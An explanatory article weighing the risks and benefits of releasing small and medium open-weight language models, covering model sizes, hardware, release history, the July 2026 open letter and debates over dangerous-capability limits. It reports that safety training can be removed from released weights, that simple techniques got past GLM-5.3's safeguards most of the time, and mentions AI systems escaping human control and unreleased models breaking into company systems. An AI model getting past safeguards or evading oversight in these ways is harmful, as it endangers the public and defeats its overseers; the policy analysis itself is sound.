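# Small and medium open-weight AI models: how dangerous they are compared with frontier models, and whether their benefits outweigh their costs

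## What open-weight models are and what counts as small, medium and large

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best-known ones are language models, programs that take in text (and increasingly images) and produce text or computer code. Companies that release open-weight models include Meta and OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI in China. Some of the models run on a home computer, while others need dozens of specialised processors. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about whether these releases do more good than harm. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model small enough to run on a gaming PC can be dangerous in the way that frontier models, the most capable models of the day, may be. They also disagree about such a model's marginal risk, which is how much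 its release adds to what an attacker could already do.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with whatever the user types. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. After trillions of predictions, the weights encode what the model has learned.

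*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, divides an advanced model into its training data, code and weights. Training is the expensive part and produces the weights. Anyone with a copy of them can use the model without paying to train it again.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users send requests through an interface. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. An open-weight developer publishes the weights, usually with enough code to run them. A fully open-source developer also publishes the training data and training code, so outsiders can inspect what went into the model and, if they have the money, rebuild it. Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can do this with weights alone.

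Companies sometimes call a model open source when "open-weight" would be more accurate. Alibaba Cloud described its April 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as "fully open-source" in an announcement that offered the weights and paid access, but no training data. Hugging Face also called Meta's new model open source in the headline of *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), but Meta's documentation page for the model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes the training data in one general sentence.

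Licences vary too. Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, its largest model. According to TechInformed, that licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but some businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to it. Licence terms probably do little to prevent deliberate misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

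A closed model can also become open-weight. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own services in July 2026 and published the weights afterwards. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reported that Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after releasing the model through its own services, to leave time for safety testing. Developers can't in practice make an open-weight model closed again, because people who have downloaded the weights keep them.

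### Total and active parameters

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, either total or active. Total parameters are all the numbers in the model. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. A token is the short word or word fragment that a language model reads or writes at a time.

In a dense model, the total and active parameter counts are the same. Muse Glimmer is dense, so it uses all of its text network's roughly 28 billion parameters, a figure given by Hugging Face, for every token it writes. (A separate component of about 2 billion parameters handles images.) Many of the larger open-weight models use a different design called mixture of experts, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, or "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, according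 to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, a little under 4%. This is higher than the share of experts used (about 1.8%) because some parts of the network are active for every token.

A model's speed depends mostly on its number of active parameters. To write one token, the hardware reads the active parameters from memory and performs roughly two arithmetic operations with each. The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, because the router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them must be kept in memory. Z.ai's documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash* gives 320 billion total parameters and 18 billion active ones. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than Muse Glimmer but takes up more than ten times as much memory.

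The two counts also make it harder to say what a model of a given size can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says mixture-of-experts models perform better than dense models with the same active count and worse than dense models with the same total. Alibaba's own tests support the first comparison. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, scored 51.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, against 41.6 for the company's slightly older dense model with 27 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the dense model scored slightly higher, 75.0 to 73.4.

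### How much memory a model needs

The basic sum is short:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision Muse Glimmer's 29.6 billion parameters take about 59 GB, which agrees with the 64 GB of graphics memory that Meta recommends for the full version. Most home users run a compressed copy instead. Quantization, the usual method, rounds each number so that it needs fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter:

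- a model with 35 billion parameters needs about 17.5 GB, and fits on a gaming card with 32 GB of memory;
- one with 753 billion needs about 377 GB;
- one with 2.8 trillion needs about 1,400 GB.

The loss of quality from rounding can be small. Meta measured an average loss of 1.0% across 15 benchmarks for its smallest build of Muse Glimmer, and 0.2% for a slightly larger one. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the first stage of fine-tuning, so 4 bits is the model's intended format rather than a compromise for people with less hardware.

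In practice, models need somewhat more memory than the formula gives. Quantized files keep some information at higher precision, so Meta's smallest file for the text network is 16.8 GB, while 28 billion parameters at exactly 4 bits would take up 14 GB. A running model also needs memory for the text it has read and written so far. Epoch AI allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 6.6 GB for 8,000 tokens of text, and about 2 GB for the supporting software. On those assumptions, the largest model that fits on NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card, has about 27 billion parameters. The limit is about 40 billion for its 32 GB successor, the RTX 5090, which Epoch priced at under $2,500.

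A 35-billion-parameter model therefore fits on the newer card with a few gigabytes left over, as long as the text is short. Models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens, and Epoch estimates that this takes 15 GB of working memory, which would be more than the card has left. Newer designs need less working memory. Muse Glimmer's layers mostly attend to only the last 2,048 tokens, and Meta puts the total memory for the model's weights and the text it is working on at around 17 GB.

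### Small, medium and large

No official standard defines size classes for language models. The classes below are a working convention based on the hardware a model needs, which determines who can run it and at what cost.

| Class | Total parameters | Typical hardware | Examples, with weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to about 35 billion | one consumer graphics card | gpt-oss-20b (11 GB), Muse Glimmer 30B (15 GB), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (17.5 GB) |
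| Medium | about 35 to 350 billion | a workstation or a single server | gpt-oss-120b (60 GB), GLM-5.3 Flash (160 GB) |
| Large | above about 350 billion | a large server or a cluster | GLM-5.2 (377 GB), Kimi K3 (1,400 GB) |

OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model has 22 billion parameters by Epoch AI's count, and the larger has roughly 120 billion, the figure in its name. Z.ai's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion total parameters, 40 billion of them active, while SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports a total of 753 billion from the published files. The difference is about 5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is too small to matter.

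The line between small and medium is fairly firm at any given time, since a model either fits on a gaming card or doesn't. But Epoch AI notes that people can run larger models by moving part of the weights into a computer's ordinary memory, or by rounding them more aggressively, if they accept slow output or poorer answers. The line between medium and large is less firm. A server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB of memory, which is enough for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits but not for the 8-bit version that Z.ai publishes. Kimi K3 is much too large for such a server, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more linked processors.

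Researchers use "small" in different ways. Epoch AI's study of small open models based its limit on the best gaming card of the time, setting it at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and raising it to 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Elsewhere, "small language model" often means one with only a few billion parameters. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that some of the ten most-downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, the main public repository, were about 400 times the size of others. They treat parameter count as a rough proxy for capability, though no longer a perfect one, and argue that models so different in size should not share a single risk assessment merely because they are all open-weight.

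### Training compute, fine-tuning and distillation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Z.ai trained GLM-5, on which GLM-5.2 builds, on 28.5 trillion tokens with 40 billion active parameters, which gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations for that stage. A small model can also take a lot of compute to train, because a developer can train it on far more text than its size would seem to call for, which raises the cost of making the model but not of running it.

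Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, on a much smaller set of data, to change what it does. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to its own records. It needs far less hardware than the original training. Hugging Face found that fine-tuning Muse Glimmer takes one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory when only a small set of added parameters is adjusted, and eight when all the weights are changed. Developers can also use fine-tuning to make a model considerably more capable. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing the architecture or the number of parameters. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI.

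Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. It passes on part of a large model's ability to a model that is much cheaper to run. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. An earlier case in Epoch AI's data suggests how much distillation can help. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same size and family, trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, that scored 62%.

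### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

After launch, the developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, filter requests and answers with classifiers (separate programs that look for dangerous content), and ban users who misuse it. When somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can repair them for everyone at once. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model.

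All of these options depend on controlling access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the options as permanently lost once the weights are released. People can copy and share the files and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. Moonshot can still filter requests and close accounts on its own paid service, but someone with bad intentions and enough hardware doesn't need to use it. Defenders therefore have the time between a frontier model's launch and the release of a similarly capable open-weight model to prepare for people using that ability without these controls. In AISI's cyber tests, that gap was a matter of months.

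One safeguard that remains when developers publish a model's weights is its training to refuse harmful requests. But people who have the weights can remove this training, often easily, according to AISI, whose testers found that safeguards hardly hindered their own evaluations of recent open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users also weakened safety training by accident when they fine-tuned a model for harmless purposes, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

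## The case for releasing modest-size models freely

The case for publishing small and medium models does not depend on their refusals holding. Supporters can grant that anyone with the weights can strip out the safety training, because they think a model well behind the frontier gives an attacker little help even then. The same model can be very useful to researchers, businesses and security teams. In steps, the argument runs:

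1. A model well below the frontier can do little harm that people could not already do with existing models, ordinary software and published information.
2. Researchers need access to the weights of capable models, but seldom to those of the largest.
3. Wide access spreads the benefits of AI and lets defenders prepare for attacks.
4. Developers should therefore be free to release modest models unless someone shows a specific danger.

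The claim about harm concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do. A small model can write a phishing email, but so can a person or many models that anyone can already download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, calls the added risk minimal when an open model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It also says that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the extra risk from open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as an open question. It is plausible that small models add little risk, but people often assert this without measuring it.

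Some research is impossible through a company's interface. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to find out what a model's internal numbers represent, so they have to read those numbers while the model runs. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that publishes open language models, told the US Senate that open researchers remained relevant despite the scale of the largest models. She credited them with the algorithms underlying ChatGPT and with important gains in training efficiency. But EleutherAI has also argued that some abilities appear only in larger models, so researchers cannot study those abilities in smaller ones. How often researchers need the biggest models probably varies by field.

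Tse and colleagues list cases that closed models serve badly: languages with few speakers online, sensitive records that must stay on the premises, and places without a reliable internet connection. Security teams can also adapt an open model and run it on their own machines. This last benefit is in tension with the first premise, since a model too weak to help an attacker may also be too weak to help a defender. But much of the benefit has nothing to do with security. A clinic summarising patient records, for example, needs a cheap and private model more than a highly capable one.

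The conclusion also depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Someone could think all three premises are probably true and still want the developer to show that a model is safe before release, because nobody can recall the weights if a danger turns up later.

Different evidence bears on each step:

| Claim | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| Modest models add little harm | Tests of dangerous skills in models of different sizes; the length of the capability lag; comparisons with what attackers already have; recorded misuse |
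| Research needs weights, but seldom the largest | Which models researchers have used, and for what |
| Access spreads benefits and helps defenders | Use of open models in science, business and security work |
| Release unless someone shows a specific danger | Whether developers can make a model safer before publishing it; estimates of total benefits and costs |

### A narrow claim and a broad one

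People who defend open weights make two claims that are easy to confuse. The narrow claim is that small and medium models are currently safe enough to publish, and the broad claim is that openness is the best policy for models of every size, including frontier models.

EleutherAI made the narrow claim when it began releasing models, and said it would keep a vastly larger model to itself. Meta's current releases also fit the claim. The company publishes Muse Glimmer but keeps the larger Muse Spark proprietary, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Even Anthropic accepts much of the claim. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to PPC Land.

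Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, hold the broad view. Huang has written that the world needs open frontier models as well as closed ones. Moonshot AI acts on this view by publishing models as large as Kimi K3.

The narrow claim depends on modest models being weak. Supporters of the broad claim have to argue that openness does more good than harm even when a model is powerful, for instance because defenders gain more than attackers or because concentrated control is the greater danger. A finding that a 30-billion-parameter model adds little risk would be almost no evidence about Kimi K3, which is more than 90 times larger, and a serious danger in Kimi K3 would not by itself justify holding back the smaller model.

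### The open letter of July 2026

The best-known recent statement of the pro-release position is an open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. A week earlier, Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict foreign open models. By PPC Land's account of that report, officials had considered cutting Chinese AI companies off from US customers through the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, and holding US companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had blocked those plans, but Kimi K3 and some departures from the White House had since shifted the balance towards restrictions.

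*Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) describes the letter as an appeal to American competitiveness. The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot. The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline. PPC Land counted 77 signatories a few days after publication, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 by 2 August. A later copy from Microsoft lists about 270, including Amazon, SpaceX and EleutherAI.

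The signatories argue that open weights lower prices by creating competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications. Customers can also keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one supplier, and match the model to the job, using frontier models for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. This part of the letter is the most relevant to modest models. If most everyday work doesn't need a frontier model, a policy that restricted only the most capable releases would preserve much of the economic gain from openness.

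The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They argue that open weights let a wide community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They offer no measurements for this and instead cite the history of open-source software, where many people read the code and fix its faults. That comparison works for a company that wants to make its own chatbot safer, since the company can install a corrected version, but it works much less well for deliberate misuse, because an attacker has no reason to install the safer version.

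The signatories also say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Amodei replied that broad access seemed at least as likely to favour the attackers. The signatories ask the government to pay for wider access to computing power and shared training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They were responding to the release of a very large model and draw no line by size or capability, so they are arguing for open models in general.

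Many signatories would also gain from what they recommend. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, while companies such as Replit build products on other developers' models and want them cheap. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from less competition, as Amodei acknowledged when he denied wanting a ban. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but the number of signatories is better evidence of how many companies depend on open models than of how safe those models are.

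### Clément Delangue's view

Delangue has called concentrated control the biggest risk in AI, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. In an August interview with CBS News (2026), he said that keeping models unreleased does not prevent harm, citing the unreleased OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems the month before. He thinks the danger arises when attackers have powerful systems and defenders have weak ones, and that publishing good models corrects this imbalance. He also told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that attackers ignore guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to equip everyone else.

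He does want some regulation. He told CBS News that companies should have to disclose cyberattacks by AI agents, and that investigators should be able to see what engineers asked an agent to do and which steps it then took.

Delangue also believes that openness speeds up research. He argues that Chinese laboratories build on one another's published work while the big American ones work "in silos" (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, more than those of any other country. Stan calls the argument convenient for a company whose whole business is hosting open models, but hard to dismiss. NVIDIA now has a commercial interest in the question too. In September it announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that NVIDIA sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue.

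His example of a successful defence supports the broad claim, but it is weaker support for modest models because Hugging Face's team investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, a large model. The example leaves open whether a small model would have been good enough. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues agree that open releases can strengthen a society's defences, but they say the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and spread to people who would misuse them.

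### History: GPT-2 and EleutherAI, 2019 to 2022

The argument over release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters and would now count as tiny. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the harms the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. At 16 bits per parameter, GPT-2 takes up about 3 GB, so an ordinary laptop can now run it.

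OpenAI released the model in stages, with a version of 124 million parameters in February, one of 355 million in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the delay gave the company time to study each version before releasing a larger one, and gave other people time to adapt.

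OpenAI learned some worrying things in those months. In a test by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Meanwhile, withholding the model was becoming less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students had published a similar model.

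One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full version of GPT-2 was an early form of the marginal-risk argument. Readers gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI considered the difference small. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had found people on public forums discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written the code to do it.

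So the feared harms were still not visible after nine months. This counts against the alarm over GPT-2, at least for unskilled users, but it is weaker evidence about other models. The monitors could watch public forums but not criminal groups or intelligence agencies, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. For most of the period, the public had only the smaller versions. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliable and coherent text.

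Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, was one of those who replicated GPT-2 in 2019. He planned to publish his copy, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, and release the result freely. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the largest open-source language model.

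In 2021 InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy had answered concerns about misuse with a justification on the group's blog. The reasons that EleutherAI published there resemble today's premises:

- Important safety research needs access to large trained models, and researchers with little money should be able to do it.
- More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper told every well-funded group that such a model was possible and fairly simple to build.
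- Restricting language models does little for a society that is already vulnerable to cheap troll farms and to disinformation spread by social media. The group compared the models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned.

It added that GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so models of that scale were not "world-endingly dangerous". But it would not take the risk with an unprecedented model of perhaps a quadrillion parameters.

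The prediction about catastrophe has held up. Developers have since published models many times the size of GPT-3, and none has ended the world, though that is a low standard for safety. The group's reasoning also had a gap. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface that it could monitor, so an uneventful first year was weak evidence of what people would do with an unmonitored copy. The 99% figure was also an opinion unsupported by data. The point about replication was stronger, because by then the group could name half a dozen other organisations that had built similar models.

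### What if modest models stop being weak?

EleutherAI used size to decide which models to release freely, at a time when size was a fair guide to ability. Size is no longer a fair guide, since models with around 30 billion parameters now far outperform GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The obvious objection to the argument for free release is therefore that it holds only while modest-size models are weak.

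The gap already seems narrow in places. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a medium model, before its release in August 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to weapons, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading open-weight models of all sizes less than a year behind the closed frontier on prominent benchmarks. George Kurtz runs CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the July letter on its first day. In November he said that open models were "getting almost as good as frontier models", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. He was worried about people getting that ability with no guardrails.

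Supporters can reply that developers should judge each release by how far it is from the frontier, whatever its size. Under a proposal by Tse and colleagues, a model that exceeds the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing and outside audits. A model level with it would go through standard evaluations, and one well below it would need only simplified checks and self-regulation. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave extra weight to the harm the gpt-oss models could add beyond what existing models allowed, and compared them with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On the biology test, the leading open models of the time did about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

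This reply answers the crude version of the objection, but it has two weaknesses. First, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small, individually acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in risk, as both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn. Second, open models can become more dangerous while staying the same distance behind the frontier. If frontier models become able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a model a year behind them may be able to do so a year later.

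Tse and colleagues deal with the second weakness by adding fixed limits. A developer would suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line" in areas such as biology or cyberattacks, however far it trails the leading models. They would also set lower warning levels for open models than for closed ones, and have developers test a version fine-tuned to do harm. Small models would usually still be easy to release, but on the basis of their test results rather than their size.

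## The case for a limit at dangerous capabilities, and the case for waiting

Z.ai, which publishes some of the most capable open models in the world, has endorsed a guide under which developers would suspend any release that crosses a red line. Support for keeping some models unpublished therefore extends beyond closed-model companies. People disagree about where the line is, who should test for it, and whether to campaign for a limit now. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants governments to require tests before release. The blogger Scott Alexander expects open models to become too dangerous eventually, but he would wait until that is obvious to everyone. Others think frontier companies are the real danger and open models are a distraction.

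### Anthropic's position

In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry's open letter, Amodei responded to accusations that the company wanted to ban open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

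Amodei has two main fears about AI, and openness matters to only one of them. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or to repress its own people. It could do this without publishing any weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its army. His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones for this second fear, wherever they come from, because developers can hardly restrain or monitor their use and cannot withdraw the weights.

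He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not help with either fear, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He would instead restrict sales of advanced chips to China, act against large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests. Acting against distillation might affect open models more than he intends. Some advocates of open models told Axios that if the government treats distillation as theft, it could end up restricting models that developers built independently (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

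For small and medium models, the most important part of the plan is the testing requirement. Developers would have to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before releasing it. Amodei welcomed industry proposals to entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wants the test results to settle whether open models carry extra risk and whether developers can reduce it.

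His main reason for expecting some models to fail is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He says protecting people against that virus would take years even in the best case, and gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would help the attackers more. He presents this as a worry to be tested and offers no measurements.

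The position is permissive towards modest models, at least for now. But Amodei doesn't say how capable a model must be before it needs testing, or what should happen to an open model that fails. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August, Alexander complained about the second omission. He wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei had left readers "to draw the obvious conclusion".

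### GLM-5.3 as a test case

That prediction soon came true. On 14 August, Z.ai attributed its two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The lab tested the model with selected security companies and then published the weights.

Anthropic's researchers examined the model in September and found that it could build complete cyberattacks without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and had given it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and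 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

Z.ai did much of what supporters of a limit ask for, but it alone decided how long to wait and whether to publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Those companies can keep that rule in place for as long as they like, whereas Z.ai's precautions could only be temporary.

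Amodei proposes making tests compulsory, but an American law would not have bound Z.ai. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too. Without a global agreement, the rule would mostly hold back American open models, while people everywhere could still download the strongest Chinese ones.

The GLM models also show that a test result can go out of date, since Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning alone. Anyone with enough skill and hardware can do the same to a published model. A developer that tests only the model it is about to publish may therefore underestimate what that model will be able to do after others fine-tune it. This applies to small models too, since they are the cheapest to fine-tune.

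### Biological weapons as the criterion

A limit also needs a criterion. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed one from Anthropic's safety policy, which is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a biological weapon and use it. The criterion focuses on amateurs because they far outnumber trained virologists and have more need of a model's help. It doesn't depend on the model's size. A small model with good knowledge of virology could meet it, while a much larger one might not if its developer had removed that material from its training data.

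It is hard to measure whether a model has reached this threshold. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which amateurs build a weapon, so developers rely on written tests and safer laboratory tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A regulator would have to decide who must prove the matter in such cases. If developers must prove that their models are below the threshold, they may have to withhold many harmless ones, but if someone else must prove that a model is above it, a dangerous model may be released.

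Greenblatt does not think people should oppose every release above the threshold. He estimates that such releases would cause many deaths on average, more than enough to outweigh the ordinary economic benefits. But he also thinks open weights help outside researchers work on a greater danger, advanced AI systems escaping human control, and that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths. He would not campaign for or against the releases, but he wants developers to test for the ability, remove virology from the training data and press for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. He also thinks release will probably do more harm than good once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. So a person can agree with Amodei about where the biological danger starts and still disagree that release should stop there.

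### SaferAI's objection

Henry Papadatos, the head of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test.

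Delangue had said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't update its defenses that quickly. Before it is safe from a newly discovered flaw, somebody has to write a fix, and staff have to install it without interrupting care, perhaps on old machines the manufacturer no longer supports. Even if a model helps both sides find flaws equally well, the side that can act on them sooner gains more.

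This objection extends Amodei's worry from biology to computer security, where people usually think defenders have a better chance. It is probably right about hospitals and similar institutions, but it is less convincing for software such as web browsers, where one company can fix a flaw for nearly all users at once. Papadatos's argument also doesn't show that closed models are safe. The Next Web reported that another nonprofit, Far.ai, had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The companies can at least block a jailbreak once they know about it.

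### The charge of self-interest

Some critics distrust Anthropic's proposals because the company would gain from having fewer open competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture". He accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open models (Fortune, 2026). The technology writer Mike Masnick complains in a headline that Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants to ban everything that makes them good (Masnick, 2026). Many supporters value open models because no company can control who uses them. If a regulator counted this lack of control as a danger, it could reject almost any capable open model without formally banning the category.

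Amodei answered in his July post that he had never aimed to protect American AI companies from competition. His tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models. In August he said people were presenting a false choice between regulation that concentrates power and wide distribution of AI through open models, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic has also backed rules that would cost it money. It endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. Axios reported that OpenAI had endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic's endorsement is evidence that it is sincere about testing, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a large company can pay for tests more easily than a small one. The effect on developers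 of small and medium models depends on where regulators set the threshold for exemption. If they set it low, a start-up with a good 30-billion-parameter model could face the same testing costs as Anthropic.

*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) argues that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion of open models shallow. Amodei's motives, whatever they are, do not affect whether defenders can keep up with a biological attack.

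### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander agrees with Amodei on most points. He doubts open weights can last, because anybody can download a model and retrain it to hack. But he calls himself neutral on the issue and thinks people who worry about AI should make their prediction publicly, then leave open models alone for now.

He begins with the danger that AI systems themselves turn against people. He says the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the closed companies learn to make their models safe, people will have six months to use those models to spot dangers and prepare before an equally capable and unsafe open model appears. If the companies don't learn how, their own models are already a danger, and open ones are not the cause of the disaster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap closer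 to four months, which would leave less time to prepare. Small models are usually further behind, so this part of the argument applies better to them than to Kimi K3.

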